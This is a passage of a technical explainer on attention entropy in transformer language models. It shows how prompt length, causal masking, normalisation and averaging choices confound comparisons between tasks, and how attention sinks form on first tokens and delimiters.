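# Attention sinks and entropy collapse as confounds in claims that language models process tasks differently

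## What is attention entropy, and how is it used to compare tasks?

Attention entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its attention over the words of a text. It is low when nearly all the attention falls on one word and high when many words share it about equally. Attention here means a numerical operation inside the transformer, the standard architecture for large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer.

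Several groups have used attention entropy to compare kinds of task. *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) interprets high entropy on mathematics prompts as a sign of computational complexity. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) treats a rise in entropy with task difficulty as a rise in cognitive load. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy, among other measurements, to argue that recall and reasoning rely on partly separate processes. Whether an entropy difference supports these interpretations depends a good deal on how the researcher calculates entropy.

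### Tokens, heads and attention weights

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often pieces of words. MIT's course notes *Transformers*, for example, split "talked" into "talk" and "ed". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, say there are usually 12 to 96 layers or more. Every layer contains an attention step, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feedforward network, which transforms each vector separately. Attention can give the vector for "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" information about the chicken.

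Attention heads do the mixing. A layer has several of them working in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. From a token's current vector a head computes three new ones. The query represents the token as the receiver of information, the key is what other tokens' queries are compared with, and the value is what the token supplies if a query gives it weight. To update token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of each token j:

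score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The dot is the dot product and d is the number of entries in a key vector. (Dot products tend to grow with d, and the division offsets this.) A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, m))

The sum runs over every token m that token i can see. Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

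output(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j)

The softmax takes the exponential of each of a query's scores, which is always positive, and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the query's attention weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0 produce weights of about 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the total is fixed, more weight on one token means less on the others.

Models that write text from left to right also prevent each token from attending to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues did this with what is now called a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. The first token in a prompt can therefore give weight only to itself, while the fourth divides its weight among the first four tokens. BERT, an older model that processes the whole text at once, has no such mask.

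### The entropy of a single query

Because the weights of one query are positive and sum to one, they have the form of a probability distribution, and Shannon's formula for entropy applies to them directly:

H(i) = −Σ a(i, j) log a(i, j)

*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) defines attention entropy this way for each query. Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and a weight of zero adds nothing to it.

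Take a query that can see four tokens.

| Case | Weights | Entropy (nats) | Divided by log 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on one token | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.68 |
| Even spread | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 1 |

For the mixture, the large weight contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 and each of the three small ones contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, so the entropy is 0.940. Raising e to this power gives a number that is easier to picture, about 2.6. The query's attention is as spread out as if it were divided evenly among 2.6 tokens.

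For four tokens, entropy is highest when attention is spread evenly, and in general the maximum for n visible tokens is log n. The shortfall from log n equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from an even spread, which is never negative and is zero only when the spread is even. The maximum grows slowly but without limit as n increases. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, encountered this with a transformer for tabular data. Each query could attend to 4 blocks in one of their datasets and 35 in the other, so the second maximum was about 2.6 times as high. They divided each average entropy by the log of the number of blocks to get normalised attention entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 regardless of n.

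With a causal mask, the query at position i can attend to only i tokens, so its maximum entropy is log i. In a four-token prompt the maximums are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. Even if every query spread its weight evenly, the average entropy would be 0.79, not log 4. A fair normalisation therefore divides each query's entropy by its own maximum and leaves out the first token, where both are zero. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a paper on removing unneeded heads, uses the effective context length when it normalises entropies under a causal mask.

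Entropy also doesn't depend on which token gets the weight. If the 0.7 in the mixture moves from the first token to the last, the entropy is still 0.940, although the head now passes on mostly different information. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cautions that a low value in its own entropy measurements does not identify the attended content or imply better performance.

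Attention entropy is also different from the model's uncertainty about its next word, though descriptions of it sometimes blur the two. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe high attention entropy as the model's uncertainty about which input matters. Uncertainty about the output has its own entropy, computed from the probabilities of the possible next tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that, within a single piece of model reasoning, one entropy was often high where the other was low. Some tokens were easy to predict even though attention was diffuse, while others, many of them words that steer the argument, were hard to predict even though attention was concentrated.

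### From thousands of entropies to one figure per task

BERT's base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a 100-token prompt yields 14,400 entropies. To compare tasks, researchers use different methods to reduce these to one or a few numbers.

The papers differ in which query positions they include and how they combine the entropies. Zhai and colleagues average over all queries. Fartale and colleagues record only the entropy at the final prompt token, where the model begins its answer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's formula sums the entropies of all queries instead of averaging them, so each additional token adds a term.

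Researchers also choose which heads and layers to include. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) averages over all of them and then correlates the result with problem difficulty in six models. *S^3* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, uses only the last four layers of Qwen3-4B because earlier work had located reasoning in late layers. For one variant of the model, entropy ranged from 0.809 nats on MATH-500 to 0.996 on AIME25, both sets of mathematics problems. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) shows the model letters and uses only the small set of heads that carry most of the attention to those letters, chosen on separate data. ItGives as its reason that an average over all heads would mix attention to the letters with attention that serves other purposes. Averaging can also hide changes in individual heads. In a model with 144 heads, a fall of one nat in a single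 head lowers the overall average by only 0.007 nats, and a rise in one head can cancel a fall in another.

Some authors remove certain tokens before measuring attention. Ballout and colleagues, for instance, hide BERT's special tokens in their attention plots and rescale the remaining weights. In *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) point out that researchers rarely report whether they kept or dropped such heavily attended tokens, and prove that the choice can reverse which of two heads has the higher entropy.

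The result also depends on whether entropy is calculated before or after averaging across heads. Suppose one head has the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and another has 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1. Each has an entropy of 0.940, so the average of the two entropies is 0.940. If the weights are averaged first, they become 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, with an entropy of 1.194. This value is higher because the heads favour different tokens, even though neither head has become less focused.

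Averaging weights across heads before computing entropy never lowers the result, because entropy is a concave function and the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026), a brain imaging paper, proves this for attention heads and shows that the two are equal only if all the heads have identical weights. With 12 heads, the excess can reach log 12, or 2.48 nats. Gupta and colleagues warn of the same error when researchers average weights over examples.

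The order of averaging can distort a comparison of tasks. Suppose two heads each put all their weight on a single token, choosing the same token on task A and different tokens on task B. Averaging the heads' entropies gives zero on both tasks. Averaging their weights first and then computing the entropy gives zero on task A but 0.693 on task B, so attention appears more diffuse on task B even though each head is equally sharp on both. The difference reflects how much the heads agree, which may be worth knowing but is a separate finding. The order does not always matter in practice. *Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026), which uses entropy to decide when a model should reason step by step about an image, tried both orders and got comparable performance. This is reassuring for that application, and other researchers have reason to run the same check.

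### From a difference in entropy to a difference in processing

Some uses of attention entropy involve no comparison between tasks. Ballout and colleagues trained BERT on nested list problems, such as finding the largest of several numbers, and compared the entropy of its layers on the same sequence. Layer 6 had the lowest entropy because, as their attention maps showed, the numbers in each sub-list gave most of their weight to the operator that governed them. Every layer processed the same text, so neither its length nor its wording could account for the difference. Different tasks usually involve different texts, so length or wording could account for a difference in entropy between them.

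The argument from entropy to processing then runs as follows:

1. Attention entropy differs between prompts of two task types.
2. So the model distributes its attention differently over the content of the prompts.
3. So the model uses different information to produce its answers.
4. So the model processes the two types of task in distinct ways.

This chain can fail for four reasons. Prompt length can undermine the move from step 1 to step 2, because more visible tokens raise the maximum possible entropy and can raise the measured entropy even if the heads are no less selective. Attention sinks can undermine the same move. These are tokens, such as the first one or a full stop, that draw much attention but add little content to the output. A change in their share of attention alters the entropy even if the remaining attention is divided exactly as before. Entropy collapse, a fall in attention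 entropy towards zero during unstable training, affects step 1 itself. It can shrink a real difference between tasks, or create a spurious one if the figures come from different models or stages of training. Finally, the weak link between a token's attention weight and its effect on the output undermines the move from step 2 to step 3.

None of the four bears on the last step, which needs separate support. A pocket calculator that adds 2 and 2 and then 3 and 5 uses different information each time but follows the same procedure. Similarly, a head that always gives its weight to the most recent noun will pick out different words in a history question and a physics question. If "distinct ways" means only that different inputs produce different internal numbers, step 4 is true of almost any two prompts and hardly worth studying. The claim becomes interesting if it means that the model uses different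 components for each task, or that the same components carry out a different operation. Fartale and colleagues make this stronger kind of claim and support it with ablations (experiments that remove or zero parts of the model) as well as entropy.

Prompt length and sinks are potential confounds. A confound is something that differs between the compared groups and could by itself produce the measured difference. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from probing, a related method in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal activations. A probe can successfully read a word's grammatical category, but particular words tend to belong to particular categories, so it may have learned only to identify the word. Its accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents grammar.

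How much a confound matters depends on the claim. Some claims are only that entropy predicts something, such as the type of task or whether the answer will be right. For example, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes the Rényi entropy, a relative of Shannon entropy, of every head and uses these values in a logistic regression to predict whether the model has answered correctly. If part of the signal came from prompt length, the predictor could still be useful, as long as length and errors were related in the same way in new data. The confound is more serious for a claim that a model computes differently on two tasks. If every mathematics prompt is longer than every factual one, token count alone identifies the task perfectly, but it is not evidence of how the model does mathematics.

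Research on probes has found the same gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe's success as correlational evidence, because activations can hold information that no later step of the computation uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements. They found that the features closest to the probe's direction are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour, and they had to intervene on features and observe the effect to identify those that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens that covered the objects changed the model's answers, even though a probe could recover little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could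 read the count from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer.

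## Can prompt length alone produce the difference?

Prompt length could account for much of the difference in at least one published comparison. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran six models on twelve categories of task, with two prompts per category. One model, BERT, is an encoder with no causal mask, and the other five are decoders, which have one. Attention entropy averaged over the six models was highest for mathematical reasoning (195.66) and lowest for scientific explanations (47.03). Every model had its highest value on mathematics, and the claim that mathematics is computationally complex is based on this pattern.

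These values are much too large to be the entropies of single queries. A query that spread its attention evenly over a million tokens would have an entropy of only 13.8 nats. The large values result from how the formula combines queries.

### A sum that grows with every token

The formula in the paper is

H = −(1 / LH) Σ a(i, j) log a(i, j)

where the sum runs over all layers, all heads, all queries i and all tokens j, and LH is the number of layers times the number of heads. Dividing by LH averages over layers and heads but not over queries.

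With a causal mask, the attention entropy of the query at position i is at most log i, so the maximum total over a prompt of n tokens is log 1 + log 2 + … + log n = log(n!). Without a mask, each query's entropy can reach log n, so the maximum total is n log n.

| Tokens in prompt | Maximum sum with mask, log(n!) | Maximum sum without mask, n log n | Maximum average per query with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
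| 10 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 42.3 | 59.9 | 2.12 |
| 30 | 74.7 | 102.0 | 2.49 |
| 70 | 230.4 | 297.4 | 3.29 |

The maximum summed attention entropy is about fifteen times as high for a 70-token prompt as for a 10-token prompt. Real attention usually falls short of the maximum, but the sum still grows with prompt length. If every query had an entropy of 1 nat except the first, which has none, the sum would be 9 nats for the 10-token prompt and 69 nats for the 70-token prompt.

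A modest difference in prompt length would be enough to produce the reported range. If a decoder's heads always spread their attention evenly, a 22-token prompt would score 48 and a 62-token prompt would score 197, even though the heads were equally unselective on both. These scores are very close to the reported averages for science and mathematics.

The prompts that the paper prints differ in length. Scientific explanations have the shortest of the twelve categories, "Explain photosynthesis." and "What causes greenhouse effect?", which average three words. Mathematics has the longest, averaging 8.5 words if each number or symbol between spaces counts as a word. Across all twelve categories, the rank correlation between average word count and reported entropy is about 0.7. The biggest exception is language tasks, whose prompts are short but have middling entropy. Those prompts contain quotation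 marks, which usually take up tokens of their own, so the word count understates their length. Twelve categories with two prompts each are weak evidence for a precise relationship, but the claim about complexity rests on the same evidence.

Agreement among the six models doesn't help rule out prompt length, because all six read the same prompts. If the mathematics prompts were the longest, a sum over queries would tend to be highest on mathematics in every model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge the small number of prompts as a limitation, but they don't report token counts, which would let readers convert the sums to averages.

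### Values too high for the printed prompts

The reported values are also higher than the printed prompts allow. The decoder Phi-1, for example, has a value of 231.94 for mathematics. With natural logarithms, a 70-token prompt can score at most 230.4 under a causal mask, so at least one of the two mathematics prompts must have had 71 tokens or more. (With base-2 logarithms, the minimum would be 54 tokens.) Heads rarely spread their attention evenly, so the actual token count would have to be higher still.

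The printed mathematics prompts are "If a train travels 60 mph for 2.5 hours, how far?" and "Solve: 2x + 7 = 19". They are roughly 15 and 8 tokens long, so their maximums are 27.9 and 10.6. These maximums average about 19, a twelfth of what the paper reports.

Several things could explain the gap. The printed prompts may be abbreviated, since "A bat and ball cost $1.10", listed under logical puzzles, is clearly only the beginning of one. The experiment may have placed each prompt inside longer instructions. Or the software may have departed from the formula, for example by summing the heads instead of averaging them. The paper doesn't print the full prompts and leaves its code to an online repository, and the size of the values remains unexplained. Under any of these explanations, the values would still depend on prompt length.

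### The mask and the comparison of architectures

The formula also affects what Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude about architectures. They suggest that the encoder distributes its attention more widely, since BERT had an average entropy of 125.58 and the decoders 77.47. But BERT has no causal mask, so its early queries can attend to many more tokens than a decoder's can. At 30 tokens, the maximum entropy is 102 for BERT and 75 for a decoder, a ratio of 1.37. The ratio of the reported averages is 1.62.

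Tokenization can account for the rest of the gap. BERT's tokenizer normally adds two special tokens to each text, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. A text with 20 tokens for a decoder would then have 22 for BERT, if they otherwise split it the same way. The maximums are 42.3 for the decoder and 68.0 for BERT, a ratio of 1.61. This calculation assumes even attention and one particular length, so it shows that the mask and the extra tokens could have caused the gap without any difference in how selectively the models attend, but it doesn't prove that they did.

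The comparison is also weak because it includes only one encoder. The decoders range from 51.09 for GPT-2 to 106.43 for StableLM-3B, a wider gap than the one between StableLM-3B and BERT. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* also compares different types of model. It reports raw entropies in nats but includes a caution that their maximums differ between the types.

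### Averaging over queries and dividing by log n

The simplest fix is to average over queries instead of summing. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) does this and compares models on test texts of the same length (2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens). Models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every test length, so the length of the test text can't explain the difference.

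Averaging entropy over queries doesn't by itself remove the effect of prompt length. The maximum average entropy rises from 1.51 for a 10-token prompt to 3.29 for a 70-token prompt. Normalising each query's entropy by its own maximum doesn't remove the effect either.

The table shows four hypothetical heads, each of which follows the same rule at every length. It gives the entropy for a query that can attend to 20 tokens and for one that can attend to 200.

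| Rule | Raw, 20 tokens | Raw, 200 tokens | Normalised, 20 tokens | Normalised, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all tokens | 3.00 | 5.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly over half of them | 2.30 | 4.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Spread evenly over four tokens | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Score one token 5 points above all others | 0.69 | 3.71 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

Dividing by log n fully corrects for length when a head attends evenly to every token. It overcorrects when a head always attends evenly to four tokens, such as the four most recent ones. That head's raw entropy is the same at both lengths, so dividing by a larger number makes it look more focused on the longer text. In general, a head that spreads its attention evenly over k of n tokens has a normalised entropy of log k / log n, which falls as n grows for fixed k. Normalised entropy stays constant only if the effective number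 of attended tokens grows as a fixed power of n, and there is no reason to expect this of every head.

The head in the last row has the opposite problem. Its raw and normalised entropy both rise with prompt length, even though its preference for one token never changes. Each additional token takes a little of the attention weight, and 199 other tokens together take more than half.

This dilution is a general property of the softmax. If a query's scores over n tokens all lie between −B and B, no token's weight can exceed e^(2B)/n, so the entropy is at least log n − 2B. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves this bound, under which entropy grows without limit as text is added. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores, so attention must eventually disperse in heads that see the whole text. *Long-Context Generalization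 with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves that normalised entropy approaches 1, the value for perfectly even attention. It proposes replacing the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

These results concern long texts. The lower bound log n − 2B is above zero only when n exceeds e^(2B), which is 148 tokens if scores range from −2.5 to 2.5 and about 22,000 if they range from −5 to 5. For a 20-token prompt, the bound may not constrain entropy. Entropy can still rise at lengths well below those where the bound requires it to, as in the last row of the table.

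*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) plots the entropy of every attention head against position in a 1.1-billion-parameter model. In the version adjusted for texts of about 8,000 tokens, heads in the lower layers came close to the maximum entropy, which is log i at position i, but most heads had about the same entropy at every position. Dividing by log i to correct for length would therefore suit the lower layers but overcorrect most of the other heads. The proportions may be different in other models, because this one is unusual in having no explicit position encoding and the adjustment tuned the sharpness of each head separately.

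The study also found that average entropy began to rise steeply once a text exceeded the model's training length of 2,048 tokens, at about the point where its predictions got worse. A similar model with a standard position encoding behaved the same way. A comparison that includes prompts beyond the training length may therefore reflect the model breaking down rather than a property of the task.

Equal normalised entropies can also hide a real difference. The most selective head in Gupta and colleagues' model for tabular data had a normalised entropy of 0.21 on both of their datasets. One dataset had 4 blocks of data to attend to and the other had 35, so the raw entropies were about 0.29 and 0.75 nats, the equivalent of attending to 1.3 and 2.1 blocks. Whether the head was equally selective on both depends on whether selectivity means the number of blocks used or that number relative to the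 blocks available.

Reporting both raw and normalised entropy is more informative than reporting either alone. If mathematics prompts are longer and have higher raw entropy but lower normalised entropy, the comparison doesn't show which task has more diffuse attention. If both are higher, heads that attend to a fixed number of tokens can't explain the difference, but dilution still can, because it raises both.

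### A conclusion that reverses

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* contains a reversal of this kind. The study examined the tokens that Qwen3 models generate during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Within each response, it compared the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy and the 20% with the highest, partly by measuring how far back in the text each group attended.

When tokens were grouped by normalised entropy, the low-entropy tokens attended slightly farther back and gave more of their weight to distant text. Grouping them by raw entropy reversed the result, and the high-entropy tokens appeared much more focused on distant text. The two analyses differed only in the definition of entropy and used the same model and method of measuring distance.

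Token position explains at least part of the difference in attention distance. A token late in a response can attend to more text, which can raise its raw entropy, and some of that text is farther away. Ranking by raw entropy therefore tends to put late tokens in the high-entropy group. The difference in distance was much smaller when the raw analysis covered only the first 512 tokens of each response.

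Normalising entropy may contribute to the opposite result by overcorrecting for the number of visible tokens. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 20 others, its normalised entropy is 0.77 when 50 tokens are visible and 0.35 when 5,000 are. Ranking by normalised entropy would therefore tend to put late tokens like this in the low-entropy group, which would then seem to attend farther back. The study doesn't test this explanation.

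One result held under every definition: low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions to accumulate a given share of their attention. This is expected, since low entropy means almost the same thing. The researchers also checked whether entropy was a stand-in for position by training models on only the first or last 20% of each response. Neither version reproduced the effects of training on low-entropy or high-entropy tokens. They conclude that attention entropy measures how concentrated attention is and should not be used to measure its distance. If changing the normalisation can reverse a finding within a single response, it can also reverse a comparison between tasks whose prompts differ in length.

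### Keeping a fixed number of tokens

Another remedy is to calculate entropy over the same number of tokens for every query. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* uses two such measures. Fixed-position entropy keeps only the weights on the first 256 visible tokens and rescales them to sum to one. Top-k entropy does the same with the k largest weights, wherever they are, and k was 256 in the study's analysis of attention distance. Every query with at least 256 visible tokens then has the same maximum entropy, log 256, or 5.55 nats.

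Both measures discard information. Fixed-position entropy describes only how a query divides the weight it gives to the first 256 tokens. If a query at position 5,000 gives 95% of its attention to the preceding paragraph, that division may have little to do with what the head is doing. Top-k entropy covers the k tokens that get the most attention, wherever they are, but ignores how much attention falls outside them. A head that gives four tokens 24.75% each has a top-4 entropy of log 4. So does a head that gives four tokens 5% each, provided no other token gets more, even though the four tokens get 99% of the attention in the first case and only 20% in the second.

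Top-k entropy has the same maximum for short and long texts, which removes one cause of length dependence, but it can still vary with length. The k highest scores in a longer text are selected from more tokens, so they may be closer together or farther apart than in a short one.

The cutoff k has to be no larger than the number of tokens visible to the earliest query in the comparison. With a cutoff of 256, both measures equal raw entropy for prompts shorter than 256 tokens, so they would change nothing for the short prompts that Moghadasi and Ghaderi print. For very short prompts, k may have to be so small that it covers only a handful of tokens.

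### Matching the prompts

Removing the difference in length before measuring anything is safer, but it can leave few examples. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) wanted to compare how Qwen3-0.6B represents reasoning and factual recall. The initial data were mathematics problems from MATH-500 and factual questions from PopQA, and token count alone identified the task with about 96.5% accuracy. Pairing prompts of nearly identical length left only 20 examples.

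Nabi then drew on two more datasets and sorted prompts into bins ten tokens wide, which yielded 200 examples of each task. Length alone still predicted the task with 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a large improvement, but a ten-token bin is wide for some entropy measures. From 20 to 29 tokens, the maximum summed entropy under a causal mask rises from 42 to 71, while the maximum average per query rises only from 2.12 to 2.46. Rough length matching is therefore much safer with an average than with a sum. Token counts should also include any template the experiment adds around the prompt, as Nabi's did.

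Researchers can avoid some of this loss of data by comparing queries at the same position, for instance the tenth token of each mathematics prompt with the tenth token of each factual one. Under a causal mask, both queries can attend to exactly ten tokens, however long the prompts are. Wang and colleagues average entropy separately for each position, although they do so to study length, not to compare tasks. A drawback is that the tenth token may complete a short question but fall in the middle of a long one.

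A more direct approach is to vary the length and measure the effect. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) does this for attention to a relevant passage. It places the same passage and question in a short context, a longer one padded with neutral text, and an equally long one padded with text that competes with the passage. Comparing the short and neutral contexts shows the effect of length, and comparing the neutral and competing contexts shows the effect of content. A fourth version hides the padding from attention but keeps the passage at its original distance from the question, which separates the effect of the number of visible tokens from the effect of distance.

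The same design would work for attention entropy. If neutral padding raised the entropy of a factual question to that of a mathematics problem, length would be enough to explain the original difference. If the two tasks still differed clearly at equal length, something else about the prompts would have to explain it. That could be their wording rather than the kind of reasoning they require, since a classifier that used only the words in each prompt identified the task with 96% accuracy in Nabi's length-matched data.

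## Why does attention collect on first tokens and delimiters?

Attention collects on first tokens and delimiters mainly because a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no visible token is relevant. During training, one token, usually the first, acquires a key that matches almost every query and a value vector close to zero. Heads can then give that token most of their weight with little effect on their output. Delimiters, such as full stops and newlines, can also become sinks.

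### The discovery of sinks

In 2019, before the pattern had a name, Clark and colleagues showed that BERT attends heavily to [SEP], the marker at the end of a text, as *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) notes. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows that BERT's early heads often attend to [CLS], its middle heads to [SEP] and its deep heads to full stops.

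Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) while looking for an efficient way to run models on very long texts. Storing the keys and values of all earlier tokens takes more memory as the text grows, so they tried keeping only the most recent ones. With the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with newlines gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

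The first tokens mattered so much because they received so much of the attention. In Llama-2-7B, the first token of a 4,096-token text often received more than half of the last query's attention weight in every layer except the bottom two. With an even spread, it would have received 0.02%. Deleting a token with over half the weight more than doubles the weights of all the others, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one.

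### Where the weight goes when no token is relevant

Many heads are useful only some of the time. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head puts its weight on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which some tokenizers place before the text.

The softmax makes such a fallback useful. Suppose a query can see 20 tokens, none of them relevant, and each has a score of 0. Each gets 5% of the weight, and the head outputs the average of their value vectors whether or not that helps the prediction. If a BOS token with a score of 5 is added in front of them, it receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or 88% of the weight, and the other 20 tokens share 12%. If one of the 20 is an apostrophe with a score of 8, the apostrophe gets 95% and the BOS token only 5%. A token with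 a fixed, fairly high score therefore takes most of the weight unless another token matches the query strongly.

The fallback works best if the sink's value vector is small. Let s be the sink mass, the total weight that a query gives to sink tokens. With one sink, the head's output is

output = s v(sink) + (1 − s) c

where c is the average of the other value vectors, using their attention weights rescaled to sum to one. If v(sink) is close to zero, the output is about (1 − s) c. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form and describes 1 − s as a gate on the head's output. At a sink mass of 0.95, the head contributes only a twentieth of c. Researchers call a head in this state dormant. In the apostrophe head, the BOS token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, as this account predicts.

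The first token suits this role because every later query can attend to it. A full stop at position 30 can't absorb weight from the 29 queries before it. Xiao and colleagues say this is why training favours initial tokens in models with a causal mask. BERT has no causal mask, so every query can also attend to a marker at the end of the text, which fits its use of [SEP] in this role.

### How researchers detect a sink

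The most common measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues' *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). For each head, they average the weight that the first token receives from all queries, including its own. If the average exceeds 0.3, they count the head as having a sink. The sink metric is the percentage of heads that pass, which was 99% for Llama-3-8B and 77% for GPT2-XL on ordinary text.

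This metric counts heads and does not measure sink mass. A head that gives the first token 31% of its attention counts the same as one that gives it 95%. If every head's average attention to the first token fell from 90% to 60%, the metric would stay the same, although the attention left for other tokens would quadruple.

The metric also depends on length. Under a causal mask, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average weight of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T over a text of T tokens, which is 0.31 for 9 tokens and 0.07 for 64. Such a head would therefore count as having a sink on a nine-token prompt. Gu and colleagues fix the length, usually at 64 tokens, for this reason. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a fixed threshold is easier to pass in short texts. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo,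 Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reduces the problem by averaging only over queries in the second half of the text.

Other rules compare the attention each token receives with the average. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, call a token a sink if it receives more than five times the average, which is 50% of the attention in a 10-token text and 5% in a 100-token text. Su and colleagues describe a similar rule with a multiple as high as 1,000. A token that received all the attention in a text would get the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could exceed 1,000 times the average.

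Su and colleagues stress that high attention is also not enough to identify a sink. The token must contribute little relative to the weight it receives. A head that gives 70% of its attention to the subject of a sentence may be doing what the task requires. Measuring the length of the value vector, or the effect of removing the token's contribution, can distinguish this case from a sink.

### How training builds a sink

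Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced the process in a one-layer, one-head transformer. Their model predicts the next character in a string. Usually, that character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeats the one before that trigger.

The feedforward network learned the probabilities and the head learned to copy. Zeroing the head's output ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions. The head therefore had nothing useful to add on ordinary characters, and it put most of its attention weight on the start token.

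A feedback loop then strengthened the sink:

1. On ordinary characters, adding other tokens' value vectors makes the prediction worse, so training raises the score of the start token, which does the least harm.
2. Most queries now add the start token's value vector to their output, so training shrinks that vector until it has almost no effect on predictions.
3. The smaller value vector makes the start token a still better place for unneeded weight, which raises its score again.

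Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after about 1,000 training steps, yet the start token's score kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long after that. Guo and colleagues prove each half of this loop for a simplified model. They show that the score grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time if the value vector is fixed at a harmless constant, and that the value vector shrinks if the score is fixed at a high level. The model can also settle at a low sink score under the proof, so the evidence that the loop pushes the score and value vector to extremes comes from the experiments.

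They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model whose developers released copies saved during training. In layer 24, the combined attention weight on the first token and the full stop rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1, while the value vectors of those two tokens became much smaller than those of other tokens. This measurement used a single short prompt about summer and winter, but the order of events matches that in the small model.

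In models of about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw attention sinks only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. The sinks were weaker with low learning rates and absent when the training data were very limited.

### Very large hidden states

A sink token tends to have an unusually large hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer. A few of its entries, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's hidden state jumps in size at the same layer where attention to it jumps.

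A huge hidden state can go with a small value vector because most models rescale each hidden state to a standard size before computing queries, keys and values. Rescaling preserves the hidden state's direction, which is largely determined by a few enormous entries. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, after two blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction for different texts. They had removed the BOS token, so this was not simply the result of every text starting with the same marker.

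A stable direction lets each head learn a fixed response to the first token. The score before scaling is

q · k = |q| |k| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the query and the key. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than average, which by itself would lower its score. But the angle between it and most queries is small enough to more than make up for this.

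Attention sinks often depend on large hidden states, but they can form without them. When Guo and colleagues trained a small model with plain gradient descent instead of the more common Adam optimizer, it still developed sinks but not large hidden states.

### Why the first position stands out

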